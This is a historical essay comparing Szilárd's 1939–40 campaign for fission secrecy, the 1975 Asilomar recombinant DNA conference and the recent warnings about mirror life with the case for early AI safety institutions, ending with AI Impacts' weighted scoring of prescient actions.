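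When Szilárd asked Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" People who agree on the odds of a danger can still disagree about how to be cautious. Szilárd later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

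In February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that a cable about secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to him too, mentioning that he was working on fission but not bringing up secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in mid-March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay its papers because he thought the majority should decide.

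On 31 March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists offered support, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

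Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science and needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A news service had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the French result, which made secrecy look pointless. Weart thinks the French might have taken the scheme more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

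On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). A British physicist decided to warn his government, and three German scientists wrote to theirs. By the end of the month German officials had held a secret meeting, and a project in the war office followed. Weart says the secrecy campaign had come "within an inch of success". This assessment is probably generous, because many people had already thought of a chain reaction. But only two groups were then doing the difficult experiment, so a delay of some months seems possible.

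The physicists tried again in 1940 to keep fission research secret, with more success. Szilárd held back his own paper on reactors. Fermi, at the request of a senior colleague, withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, using the element later named plutonium. In June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled what American scientists published on the subject, without government involvement.

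The main change since April 1939 was the war. German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army when Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. The best evidence is the carbon measurement. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. They might have corrected this mistake if they had seen Fermi's figure. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. The German programme also fell far behind for other reasons, including the emigration of about half of the German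 nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933.

The secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb when they noticed that the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. Wellerstein nevertheless considers the campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, because it led to a system of publication review that its creators expected to be temporary and that later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy.

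### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Szilárd drafted a letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German nuclear research. Szilárd needed a famous signatory. He also thought that Einstein, unlike most scientists, wasn't afraid of making a fool of himself, as The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* recounts. Roosevelt responded by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium.

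Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but Wellerstein disagrees. Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs already knew about fission and used the letter to get the president's attention. The committee paid for experiments to test whether reactors or bombs were feasible, and by 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to build in time for use in the war.

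The MAUD report, written by British scientists in 1941, found that the United States could build a bomb, but Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American committee, filed it away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied and persuaded several influential Americans to take the report seriously. Vannevar Bush then took control of fission research and moved it towards production in late 1942.

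The spending figures support this account. By Ord's count, the American programme spent about $15 million in the three years after the committee began and $1.8 billion in the three years after that. Grace also finds no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein thinks some other part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee, though he admits his interpretation is stronger than most historians'. Ord gives Szilárd more credit, for doing the most to get the American government involved and for securing money for early experiments, but he doesn't claim that the early committee used its time well.

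A more effective letter might not have made the world safer. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on Szilárd and the later "missile gap", points out that Germany decided against a full bomb programme in 1942. It argues that fear of a German bomb mainly sped up a one-sided American effort. After the war Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

The fear of a German bomb was largely a false alarm in hindsight, but it was reasonable at the time. Ord notes that Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have paid for a bomb.

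A 1940 warning by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, did bring the bomb closer, and it is better evidence than Szilárd's letter for the charge that warnings can hasten a danger. They calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily. They warned the British government that Germany might build one and recommended having a similar bomb as a counter-threat. Their memorandum led to the committee that wrote the MAUD report.

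### Berger's six features

Szilárd's problem looked very different before and after the discovery of fission, as the features on Berger's list show:

| Feature | 1934–38 | 1939–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | No comparable weapon existed | No comparable weapon existed |
| Low scientific concern | Leading physicists dismissed the idea | Physicists disagreed, then mostly cooperated |
| Complex prediction | Depended on an unknown reaction | Depended on measurable physics and the cost of separating uranium |
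| Specificity | The patent helped only if the reaction existed | Secrecy helped mainly if Germany might build a bomb |
| Little feedback | Experiments found no suitable element | Quick results on the physics, little news of Germany |
| Early action | Up to 11 years ahead | Five or six years ahead |

Szilárd achieved least in the years when conditions were worst. This fits Berger's pessimism, although one man's career can't show which condition mattered most. His first efforts also came less than fifteen years before the bomb, so they miss the threshold for early action unless he expected the bomb to take longer than it did, as AI Impacts thinks he may have.

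Lack of feedback remained a serious problem throughout the war, and the Allies worked for years without knowing whether they had a competitor. A *Book Review Roundtable* on nuclear spying quotes one reviewer's conclusion that the Americans had to reach German scientists before they could be confident Germany wasn't building a bomb.

### What an institute could have done in 1934

An institute founded in the year of Szilárd's patent would have had more than four years to prepare before anyone discovered fission. Its obvious project would have been to search for a reaction that released extra neutrons. Szilárd planned to bombard many elements to see which ones worked, but he wanted to start with iridium (element 77), not uranium (element 92). Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that such nuclei might be breaking apart, but she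 offered no proof and few people paid attention. A well-funded institute looking for extra neutrons might have tested uranium and detected them.

That could have been a disaster. The Americans took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working bomb. If the institute had discovered fission in 1935, the same pace would have produced a bomb in 1941 or 1942, during a war that Germany was winning for much of that time. Governments at peace would probably have moved more slowly, but there would still have been a risk. According to Physics World, Szilárd was later glad that he hadn't begun his search in Britain, because it might have given Germany the bomb first.

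Preparing for secrecy would have been safer and more useful. No part of the 1939 scheme depended on how fission worked. The institute could have agreed in advance how journals would register a discovery without printing it, and recruited respected physicists whom Joliot-Curie trusted. It could also have paid young researchers who gave up publications. Szilárd proposed such payments to the Briggs committee, but only after the war had begun.

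Szilárd had only about three months between hearing of fission and Joliot-Curie's final refusal on 7 April 1939. If the institute had taken 29 months from its announcement to bring in researchers, as CSER may have done, its founders would have had to announce it by November 1936, about two years before fission was discovered.

But they might not have been able to recruit anyone in 1936. The physicists whose support they needed thought the danger was imaginary, and even in 1939 Fermi agreed to secrecy only reluctantly. The staff would have spent years planning to conceal a discovery that might never be made. Szilárd wanted to create a broader organisation, the "Bund", which would train promising teenagers to think together about humanity's biggest problems. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes how that project failed.

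An institute that survived into the war might have helped with a different risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that it couldn't, but secrecy ruled out external review. Ord thinks a separate team should have checked the work. He compares the case with the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which was three times as powerful as predicted because Los Alamos scientists had misjudged one of the ingredients. Outside physicists whom the government trusted could have done such a review, though it might not have trusted an institute known for opposing the bomb.

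### After Hiroshima

The scientists began thinking about nuclear policy before the bomb was ready. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive* describes the Jeffries Report, which some of them wrote in 1944 on the implications of nuclear energy. In May 1945 the director of the Chicago laboratory that had designed the plutonium reactors let the physicist James Franck organise a study of the bomb's political and social implications, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Franck's group, which included Szilárd, issued its report in June, by which time the government was deciding how to use the bomb against Japan.

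The *Bulletin* grew out of this Chicago group at the end of 1945. Its founders wanted to warn the public and policymakers about nuclear war, and it later took up other technological threats. Ord calls it a major legacy of the atomic scientists' strategic thinking. Its influence on policy is hard to measure, since a journal can inform many people without changing a particular decision.

Scientists who organised politically had one clear success, when they lobbied Congress to put civilians in charge of atomic energy. They failed to get international control, as the Federation of American Scientists, also founded in 1945, acknowledges in its *President's Message*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the main American proposal for such control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, for lessons about later technologies with large military and economic benefits.

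Pugwash, named after the Canadian village where its first meeting took place in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Historians often give it some credit for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground tests. The proposal kept the two governments talking, but they couldn't agree on inspections, so the treaty didn't cover underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout also pushed leaders towards a treaty, so Pugwash's share of the credit is uncertain.

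Szilárd designed the Council for a Livable World to influence votes directly. Its supporters gave money to Senate candidates who favoured arms control, and concentrated on small states where campaigns were cheap. In 1962 they backed George McGovern, who won his seat in South Dakota by 597 votes, so their money may well have decided the result. The Senate approved the test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19, a margin too wide for their donations to have decided the outcome.

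Szilárd may have had more influence through his ideas. The political scientist Emanuel Adler credits him with anticipating the nuclear stalemate about a decade before arms control became a prominent idea, and with influencing people who did advise governments. But the gains of arms control are not secure. The Princeton physicist Zia Mian describes a turn from restraint back towards preparing to fight nuclear wars. He thinks this shift exposes contradictions in using arms control to end the nuclear threat, and he looks for lessons in Szilárd's organising.

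By the time Pugwash first met, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had nuclear weapons. These institutions could help governments manage the arms race, but they came too late to prevent it. Whether earlier institutions could have prevented it depends on how much influence scientists could have had.

### Advice from outside

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* that scientists had very little influence. They conclude that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". Scientists with prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders could still be ignored. Langosco (2022) reviewed the report in *Linkpost*.

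In 1944 Niels Bohr urged the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. Churchill was hostile and thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed with him, but a month later he signed a secret agreement with Churchill to keep the project hidden and put Bohr under surveillance.

Szilárd had no more success in 1945, when he and 69 others who worked on the Manhattan Project signed a petition against using the atomic bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The Nuclear Museum notes that his first draft had opposed any use of the bomb. The petition probably never reached President Truman, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, dismissed many of the signatories.

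Langosco wasn't fully convinced that people who want influence must hold power themselves, but he accepted a weaker version of the argument, that they need to understand the institutions they deal with. In the comments on his review, one reader suggested that Bohr and Szilárd failed because the task was very hard. Langosco quoted a Future of Humanity Institute report which found that better policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945 or 1946. Chance also played a part. Szilárd had just won support for getting a memorandum to Roosevelt when Norman Hilberry came to tell him that the radio had reported the president's death.

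Other events count against the strong version of this claim. Oliphant held no office in the American government, but he helped turn its stagnant programme into an enormous one. Frisch and Peierls had even less standing when they wrote to the British government. In 1969 the biologist Matthew Meselson, an outside adviser, helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, though the military didn't greatly value them.

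Bush had far more authority than Szilárd, but he also failed to secure international control. He pressed the Secretary of War hard for it, and in September 1945 he warned Truman that the alternative was a secret arms race. In these cases, scientists could often get governments to do what already suited them, such as building a powerful weapon during a war, but rarely persuaded them to give up a major advantage.

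The scientists were often right about the facts. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that most experts, with Bush and Groves as prominent exceptions, expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build a bomb. The first Soviet test came after four years, but the accurate forecasts evidently did little to slow the arms race.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

For AI organisations, the nuclear case most strongly supports preparing arrangements that don't depend on technical details, such as agreements about what to publish and outside teams ready to check a laboratory's safety claims. These arrangements take years to build and may have to work within weeks. The case for early technical work is much weaker, because Szilárd designed his chain reaction around the wrong physics.

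Ord draws a further lesson from Soviet spying, which bears on Hanson's advice to wait. Secrets from the American and British bomb programmes reached the Soviet Union roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. If AI laboratories leak as fast, the leader would have little time to pause for safety before rivals caught up. Research on control would therefore have to happen alongside research on capabilities, rather than just before powerful AI becomes generally intelligent, as some people have suggested. Ord concedes that the Soviet Union had an unusually good spy network. The argument also matters less if competitors are already close behind, since leaks would then do little to shorten the lead.

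He lists several differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI isn't primarily a weapon, nobody is developing it in the middle of a world war, and companies do most of the development. Outsiders can influence companies in ways that Szilárd couldn't influence the Manhattan Project, such as through the press, the courts or the companies' employees. However, commercial secrecy can also hide dangers.

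The danger is also different. Szilárd mainly feared that a particular enemy would build a weapon and use it deliberately, so it made sense to keep discoveries from that enemy or build the weapon first. Neither response helps much if the builders lose control of their own machine, which is what MIRI fears. AI also has no measurement that would settle as much as the number of neutrons per fission did. Fermi turned his experiments into a reactor-building programme once the numbers were good enough, but AI researchers can look at the same test results and still disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility.

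Langosco points out that many AI researchers take the risk seriously but don't make the crucial decisions, such as whether to train a far larger model. The heads of three leading laboratories, who do make such decisions, have expressed the same concern by signing the 2023 statement on extinction. Bush's experience suggests their concern may not be enough if each expects a competitor to go ahead.

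## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar conference of 1975

Szilárd struggled for years to persuade physicists to hold back their results. The molecular biologists of the 1970s went further and stopped some of their own experiments, about a year after they first voted to raise the alarm. Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Once scientists put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it whenever it divides and may also use it to make something new, such as human insulin.

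### From a cancelled experiment to federal rules

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, to bacterial DNA. The group planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed and argued back, but he consulted colleagues, and most of them disliked the idea too. According to Grace, Baltimore recalled that they thought the danger improbable "but could not argue that it was zero". Berg put the experiment on hold.

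At a Gordon Research Conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards and, by a smaller majority, to publish the letter. Singer and Soll (1973), who had chaired the conference, warned in the letter that scientists might eventually create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

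The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They conceded that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had just done the first cloning experiment together, both signed the request. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

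About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The organisers doubted that the meeting would agree on anything. On the last evening, the lawyers explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment harmed someone, and Berg remembered that several listeners "blanched". The organisers didn't want a vote the next day because they expected to lose, but the participants insisted on one, and no more than five or six people opposed any point. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind, was one of the opponents.

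*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The lowest level required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered air. The statement recommended deferring a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. It also recommended biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

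The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in mid-1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres contain about $10^{13}$, and a spill would leave

$$10^{13} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{5}$$

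survivors, or about 100,000. Weakened bacteria were therefore a useful addition to physical barriers but a poor substitute for them. The organisers had asked for rules that were strict at first and looser as evidence came in, and the NIH followed that plan. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were free of regulation, and pupils at good high schools were doing them.

### How closely the case resembles AI safety

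In her 2015 study, Grace examined whether Asilomar had the six features that made Alexander Berger doubtful about AI safety work. She used histories and participants' accounts, and interviewed Berg, Baltimore and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who wasn't at the conference but has worked in the field since about that time. MIRI warns that nobody separately vetted the conclusions, as with her study of Szilárd.

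| Feature | Asilomar | AI safety in comparison, as of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Partial: new organisms, but familiar kinds of harm | More novel |
| Low scientific concern | Absent: leading biologists ran the effort | Present to a greater degree |
| Complex prediction | Present | No clear difference |
| Specificity | Mostly present, except for laboratory safety | Mixed, and hard to compare |
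| Little feedback | Present | Hard to compare |
| Early action | Absent | Present |

The predictions were complex because a single scenario could involve virology, bacteriology and epidemiology, and few participants knew all three. One researcher proposed giving *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, in the hope that people could live on plants they can't normally digest. A colleague pointed out that cellulose also provides roughage, so if the altered bacteria spread through the human population, bowel disease and cancer might become more common. Nobody had a standard method for estimating how likely this was.

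The Asilomar organisers had two important advantages that Yudkowsky lacked in 2000: the respect of other scientists and a funder that could enforce the rules. Three of the five organisers won Nobel prizes, Baltimore later in 1975. Other biologists wanted the good opinion of the people on Berg's committee, which had asked for the moratorium, and the NIH could cut off funding to anyone who ignored the later guidelines.

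The sharpest difference is timing. Baltimore told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away, because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered some discussion of the longer term, but it was about benefits such as gene therapy and crops that make their own fertiliser. The 1975 statement mentions that serious problems might arise "in the longer term" from industrial use. But industry moved quickly, and doctors were testing recombinant insulin on people by 1980. Maxine Singer, another organiser, wrote in 1978 that predicting when particular scientific advances would come was "a foolish exercise doomed to failure".

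The biologists could start late because they controlled when the danger would arrive. In the rule $S = A - P$, $A$ is fixed, but this danger could come only from experiments they were about to do themselves. By stopping, they postponed $A$ until they had finished preparing, which took about two years from the moratorium letter to the NIH guidelines. If AI companies could reliably do the same, the case for founding institutes decades ahead would be much weaker. Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, suspects that scientists would find it harder to reach such a voluntary agreement now, because in 1975 the field was small and there was less competition and commercial pressure.

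They also needed little new knowledge to prepare. Microbiologists already knew how to handle dangerous organisms, and the main task was to get biochemists to do the same. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen recombinant DNA technology years ahead, and Baltimore said the new methods took him completely by surprise. So Asilomar was a large and fairly competent response made without earlier research on the specific danger.

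Earlier discussions of ethics and safety may have helped. In 1970 Singer invited Berg and the bioethicist Leon Kass to dinner, and Kass afterwards sent his recommendations, which included writing to a journal to draw attention to ethical problems. Three years later Singer co-wrote the public letter to the Academy, though Grace couldn't tell whether Kass had influenced Singer. In January 1973 Berg also organised a smaller Asilomar conference on biological hazards, so many of those involved had thought about laboratory safety before Boyer described his method.

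### Several kinds of success

Asilomar was very successful at getting people to comply. Scientists around the world obeyed the moratorium even though no law required it. Companies didn't depend on NIH money and were free to ignore the guidelines, but Berg says they followed them more closely than almost any university did. He thinks they feared pickets and closure if their neighbours learned that they had cut corners, and they could also afford better facilities.

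Most members of Berg's committee thought there was probably little or no risk even when they called for the moratorium. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

It is harder to judge whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that safety procedures halve the rate. The procedures would prevent half the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the organism would wreck civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month.

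Her example can be taken further. If escapes happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of having none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For a 90% chance of getting through fifty years without one,

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.9}{50} \approx 0.0021$$

which is about one escape every 475 years. Starting from one a month, the procedures would have to cut the rate by a factor of about 5,700. Rules that do a lot of good against ordinary accidents may be nearly useless against a disaster that only has to happen once.

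The weakened bacteria were also tougher than their designers thought. Most lacked a gene for making an essential nutrient, so they were supposed to starve outside the laboratory. Church and his colleagues later repeated some of the experiments and found that these strains could feed on the contents of burst wild *E. coli*, which they might well meet in a sewer.

The improvement in ordinary laboratory safety was probably the conference's most valuable result. The new field had attracted biochemists who sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth and poured gallons of bacterial culture down the sink, which horrified colleagues experienced with pathogens. The guidelines forced them to learn safer habits. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the 1975 statement also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories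 worldwide now use.

Federal legislators proposed controls but never passed any. In 1976, however, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for three months and then extended the ban to six months. Berg thinks that people lost interest in a national ban because of the prospect of commercial products, so the scientists' self-regulation may deserve only part of the credit for the lack of federal legislation. The scientists wanted to avoid legislation, but avoiding it was a success for everyone else only if their own rules were better than the laws would have been.

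### A precaution against an absent danger

The moratorium wasn't necessarily a mistake just because the danger turned out to be absent. Suppose that in 1974 there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that unrestricted experiments would start an epidemic that killed a million people, and that the rules would have prevented half of such epidemics. These figures are invented. The rules would then have saved

$$0.001 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 500$$

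lives on average. They were worth having if the delay to new medicines, and whatever else they cost, did less harm than that. Yet in 999 cases out of 1,000 there would have been no epidemic anyway, and people looking back would have seen a moratorium against nothing.

The absence of an epidemic is therefore weak evidence about whether the biologists' caution was reasonable. A safe outcome was 99.9% likely if the true chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000, and almost certain if it was 1 in a million. The two estimates would justify very different policies, but what happened is almost equally consistent with both.

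The biologists may have overlooked a good reason to think the experiments safe. In September 1974 the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis wrote to Berg that bacteria must already be picking up foreign DNA in nature, including in the human gut. Davis argued that any advantageous combinations would already be widespread, so new ones made in a laboratory were unlikely to spread. Scientists have since found that cells and microbes take up foreign DNA all the time. Many of Berg's colleagues now say they should have known better, but Berg maintained that it was sensible to be prudent without data. His defence seems right for 1974, when Davis had a strong argument but few measurements to support it, though it would have been much weaker by 1980.

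The biologists also limited the harm from mistakes by making their rules easy to correct, as Collingridge later recommended. The two-year delay was painful for Watson, who said that for a couple of years he thought only about regulations, but science recovered. A law might have lasted much longer. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010), objects that the NIH dismantled the controls without anything like adequate knowledge of the hazards. If she is right, the good record since then is partly due to luck. Flexible rules can be loosened too soon, especially by people who find them inconvenient.

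### What the organisers left out

Baltimore announced at the opening session that the conference would not discuss military uses or the genetic engineering of people. He and Berg later said this narrow focus was a main reason the meeting succeeded. Scientists could decide how to handle a bacterium, but they felt unqualified to settle ethical questions for everyone else and had no control over germ warfare. According to Rice University, however, the conference left out weapons because people thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with them.

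The omission was serious, because it emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer biological weapons. Church thinks the conference should have been worrying about deliberate misuse. One of its working groups called for a treaty to ban military use, and Baltimore later wrote to the US arms control agency to ask whether the existing convention covered such weapons. But the conference spent nearly all its effort on accidents, which turned out to be the smaller danger.

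Grace takes much of the criticism from *Genetic Alchemy*, a 1982 history by Sheldon Krimsky. He complained that the participants considered only experiments they wanted to do themselves, and ignored commercial and other uses. Most came from fields that stood to gain from the research. Few were specialists in health, and none represented environmental interests. The people setting the limits wanted to get back to work, and many wanted to avoid government involvement.

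This probably affected their judgment. Berg was struck by how readily scientists saw the risks in other people's experiments and denied them in their own. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the affair, didn't claim to be any better. He said "a shade comes over your eyes when the problems affect your own work". He was free to worry about recombinant DNA because he understood the technique but didn't need it for his career. This is a good argument for risk institutions whose staff know a technology well and have nothing to gain from building it.

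Other participants thought the pressure was towards too much caution. Boyer called the conference "a nightmare", and Cohen said people were afraid to disagree openly. Both sides' complaints may be fair, since a small group of eminent organisers can suppress objections from either. *Taking responsibility*, an essay on the conference's legacy, argues in its abstract that self-regulation won scientists autonomy for a while but eventually made the public distrust them. Berg's claim that openness earned trust is compatible with this if the trust didn't last.

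### Borrowing the name

Asilomar is now a byword for responsible science. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes that people have greeted both gene editing and AI by asking whether this is "another Asilomar moment". AI researchers first borrowed the setting in 2009, for a panel set up by their main professional association. Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried* reports that they chose the place to recall the 1975 conference. The computer scientist Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, recalls in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, that the panellists wanted careful study but saw no great urgency, and found the warnings from outside their field too alarmist. Five years after the panel met, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

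The Future of Life Institute held a larger conference at Asilomar in January 2017. All three founders of CSER spoke or sat on panels, and the participants agreed on 23 principles for making AI beneficial. CSER (2017) reports that more than 1,500 people had signed them by the end of the month. The principles had a wider scope than the 1975 rules but were far less specific about what anyone had to do. A biologist in 1976 could look up an experiment and find out what kind of laboratory it needed, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the requirement. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, class the AI principles with other industry-driven principles and use the history of biotechnology to criticise them.

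In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely treats an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. The 1975 conference is famous for this process, but the AI meetings held at Asilomar in 2009 and 2017 did not follow it. Greely also points out that there have been too few real examples to judge whether the process works.

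Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work again. In a 2001 passage that Peterson reprints, he wrote that the 1975 scientists had acted before an entrenched opposition could form, whereas newer disputes were often mixed up with economic interests and conflicts of values. Disputes over AI involve many such interests and conflicts.

The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 partly supports his view. About 300 people attended, chosen to be far more diverse than the original participants, and this time the programme included biological weapons and AI. They spent three months drafting 27 "entreaties" rather than a joint statement, and each entreaty needed the support of only 10% of attendees. An interviewee in a report by Michigan Public (2025) found it hard to imagine another meeting like the first, because the tools for altering genes are now cheap and widespread.

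One example from the 2025 discussions shows how much harder containment has become. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that can write genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online. An airlock can keep a bacterium inside a building, but there is no way to recall a file that people have already copied. The entreaty on AI proposes graded levels of access to data, modelled on biosafety levels, but acknowledges that these wouldn't be enough alone.

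### How far the precedent reaches

Asilomar is good evidence for a temporary pause when the danger is uncertain, the few people who could cause it know each other well, and someone can use the time to write workable rules. It also shows that respected scientists will sometimes accept setbacks to their own careers because of a risk that nobody has demonstrated. It can't show that they would have given up the research permanently if the danger had looked real. Grace leaves that question open, noting that some participants opposed any limit on science on principle.

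The conference offers almost no evidence about whether to found an institute decades before a danger arrives, because nobody there tried to prepare that far ahead. People overreach when they cite it as proof that early AI safety work can succeed, or cite the fact that no epidemic followed as proof that early concern is foolish.

A recent warning about mirror life comes closer to testing that kind of foresight. Living things build their proteins and DNA from molecules that can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and each kind of molecule has the same handedness in every known organism. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise many invaders by molecular shape, and that the viruses that infect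 ordinary bacteria might not be able to infect it. No one can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

This warning falls a few years short of Berger's fifteen-year threshold for early action, but it gave much more lead time than the 1974 warning. It also counts somewhat against Hanson's view that people need to see a system before they can do useful work on controlling it, because immunologists know enough about existing bacteria to reason about one that doesn't exist. However, they used that knowledge to recommend against building it, which is easier than designing a way to control it.

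Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who signed the warning, had worked towards a mirror cell before she gave it up. She attended the 2025 meeting, where participants agreed more easily about mirror life than about much else. Biosafety Now's campaign newsletter *spineless again* complains that they reached no consensus on research with dangerous pathogens, although laboratories have already made new viruses that might start a pandemic. Timing partly explains the difference. Hardly anyone's career depends on mirror bacteria yet, so scientists lose little by renouncing them, whereas limits on existing pathogen research would stop work that people are doing now. Acting early therefore makes agreement easier, but the agreement on mirror life is untested and will become much harder to keep once a laboratory is close to succeeding.

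## How often early preparation and early alarm have been right

Szilárd's warnings and the Asilomar conference are only two cases, and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts looked for more. AI Impacts wanted cases in which people had acted early under conditions as difficult as those of AI safety work. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covers 20 leads, which the project found by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty.

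### Twenty leads at half an hour each

Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each lead and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. Six of them came from Berger's list, and the seventh was how severe the threat was. High ratings went to cases that fitted the difficult pattern, so a high rating for feedback meant that the people preparing had very little of it. The composite score was a weighted average. The ratings below are invented, but the weights are Korzekwa's:

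| Criterion | Weight | Invented rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 | 7.1 | 142 |
| Little feedback | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Complex prediction | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Novelty | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Severity | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Low scientific concern | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Specificity | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 44 | | 271 |

The composite score is

$$\frac{271}{44} \approx 6.2$$

Korzekwa calculated the rating for years in advance with a formula that gives 2.75 for no notice, 7.1 for ten years and 9.6 for twenty. If the people in this example had acted twenty years ahead instead of ten, the example's score would rise to 7.3, higher than any in the survey.

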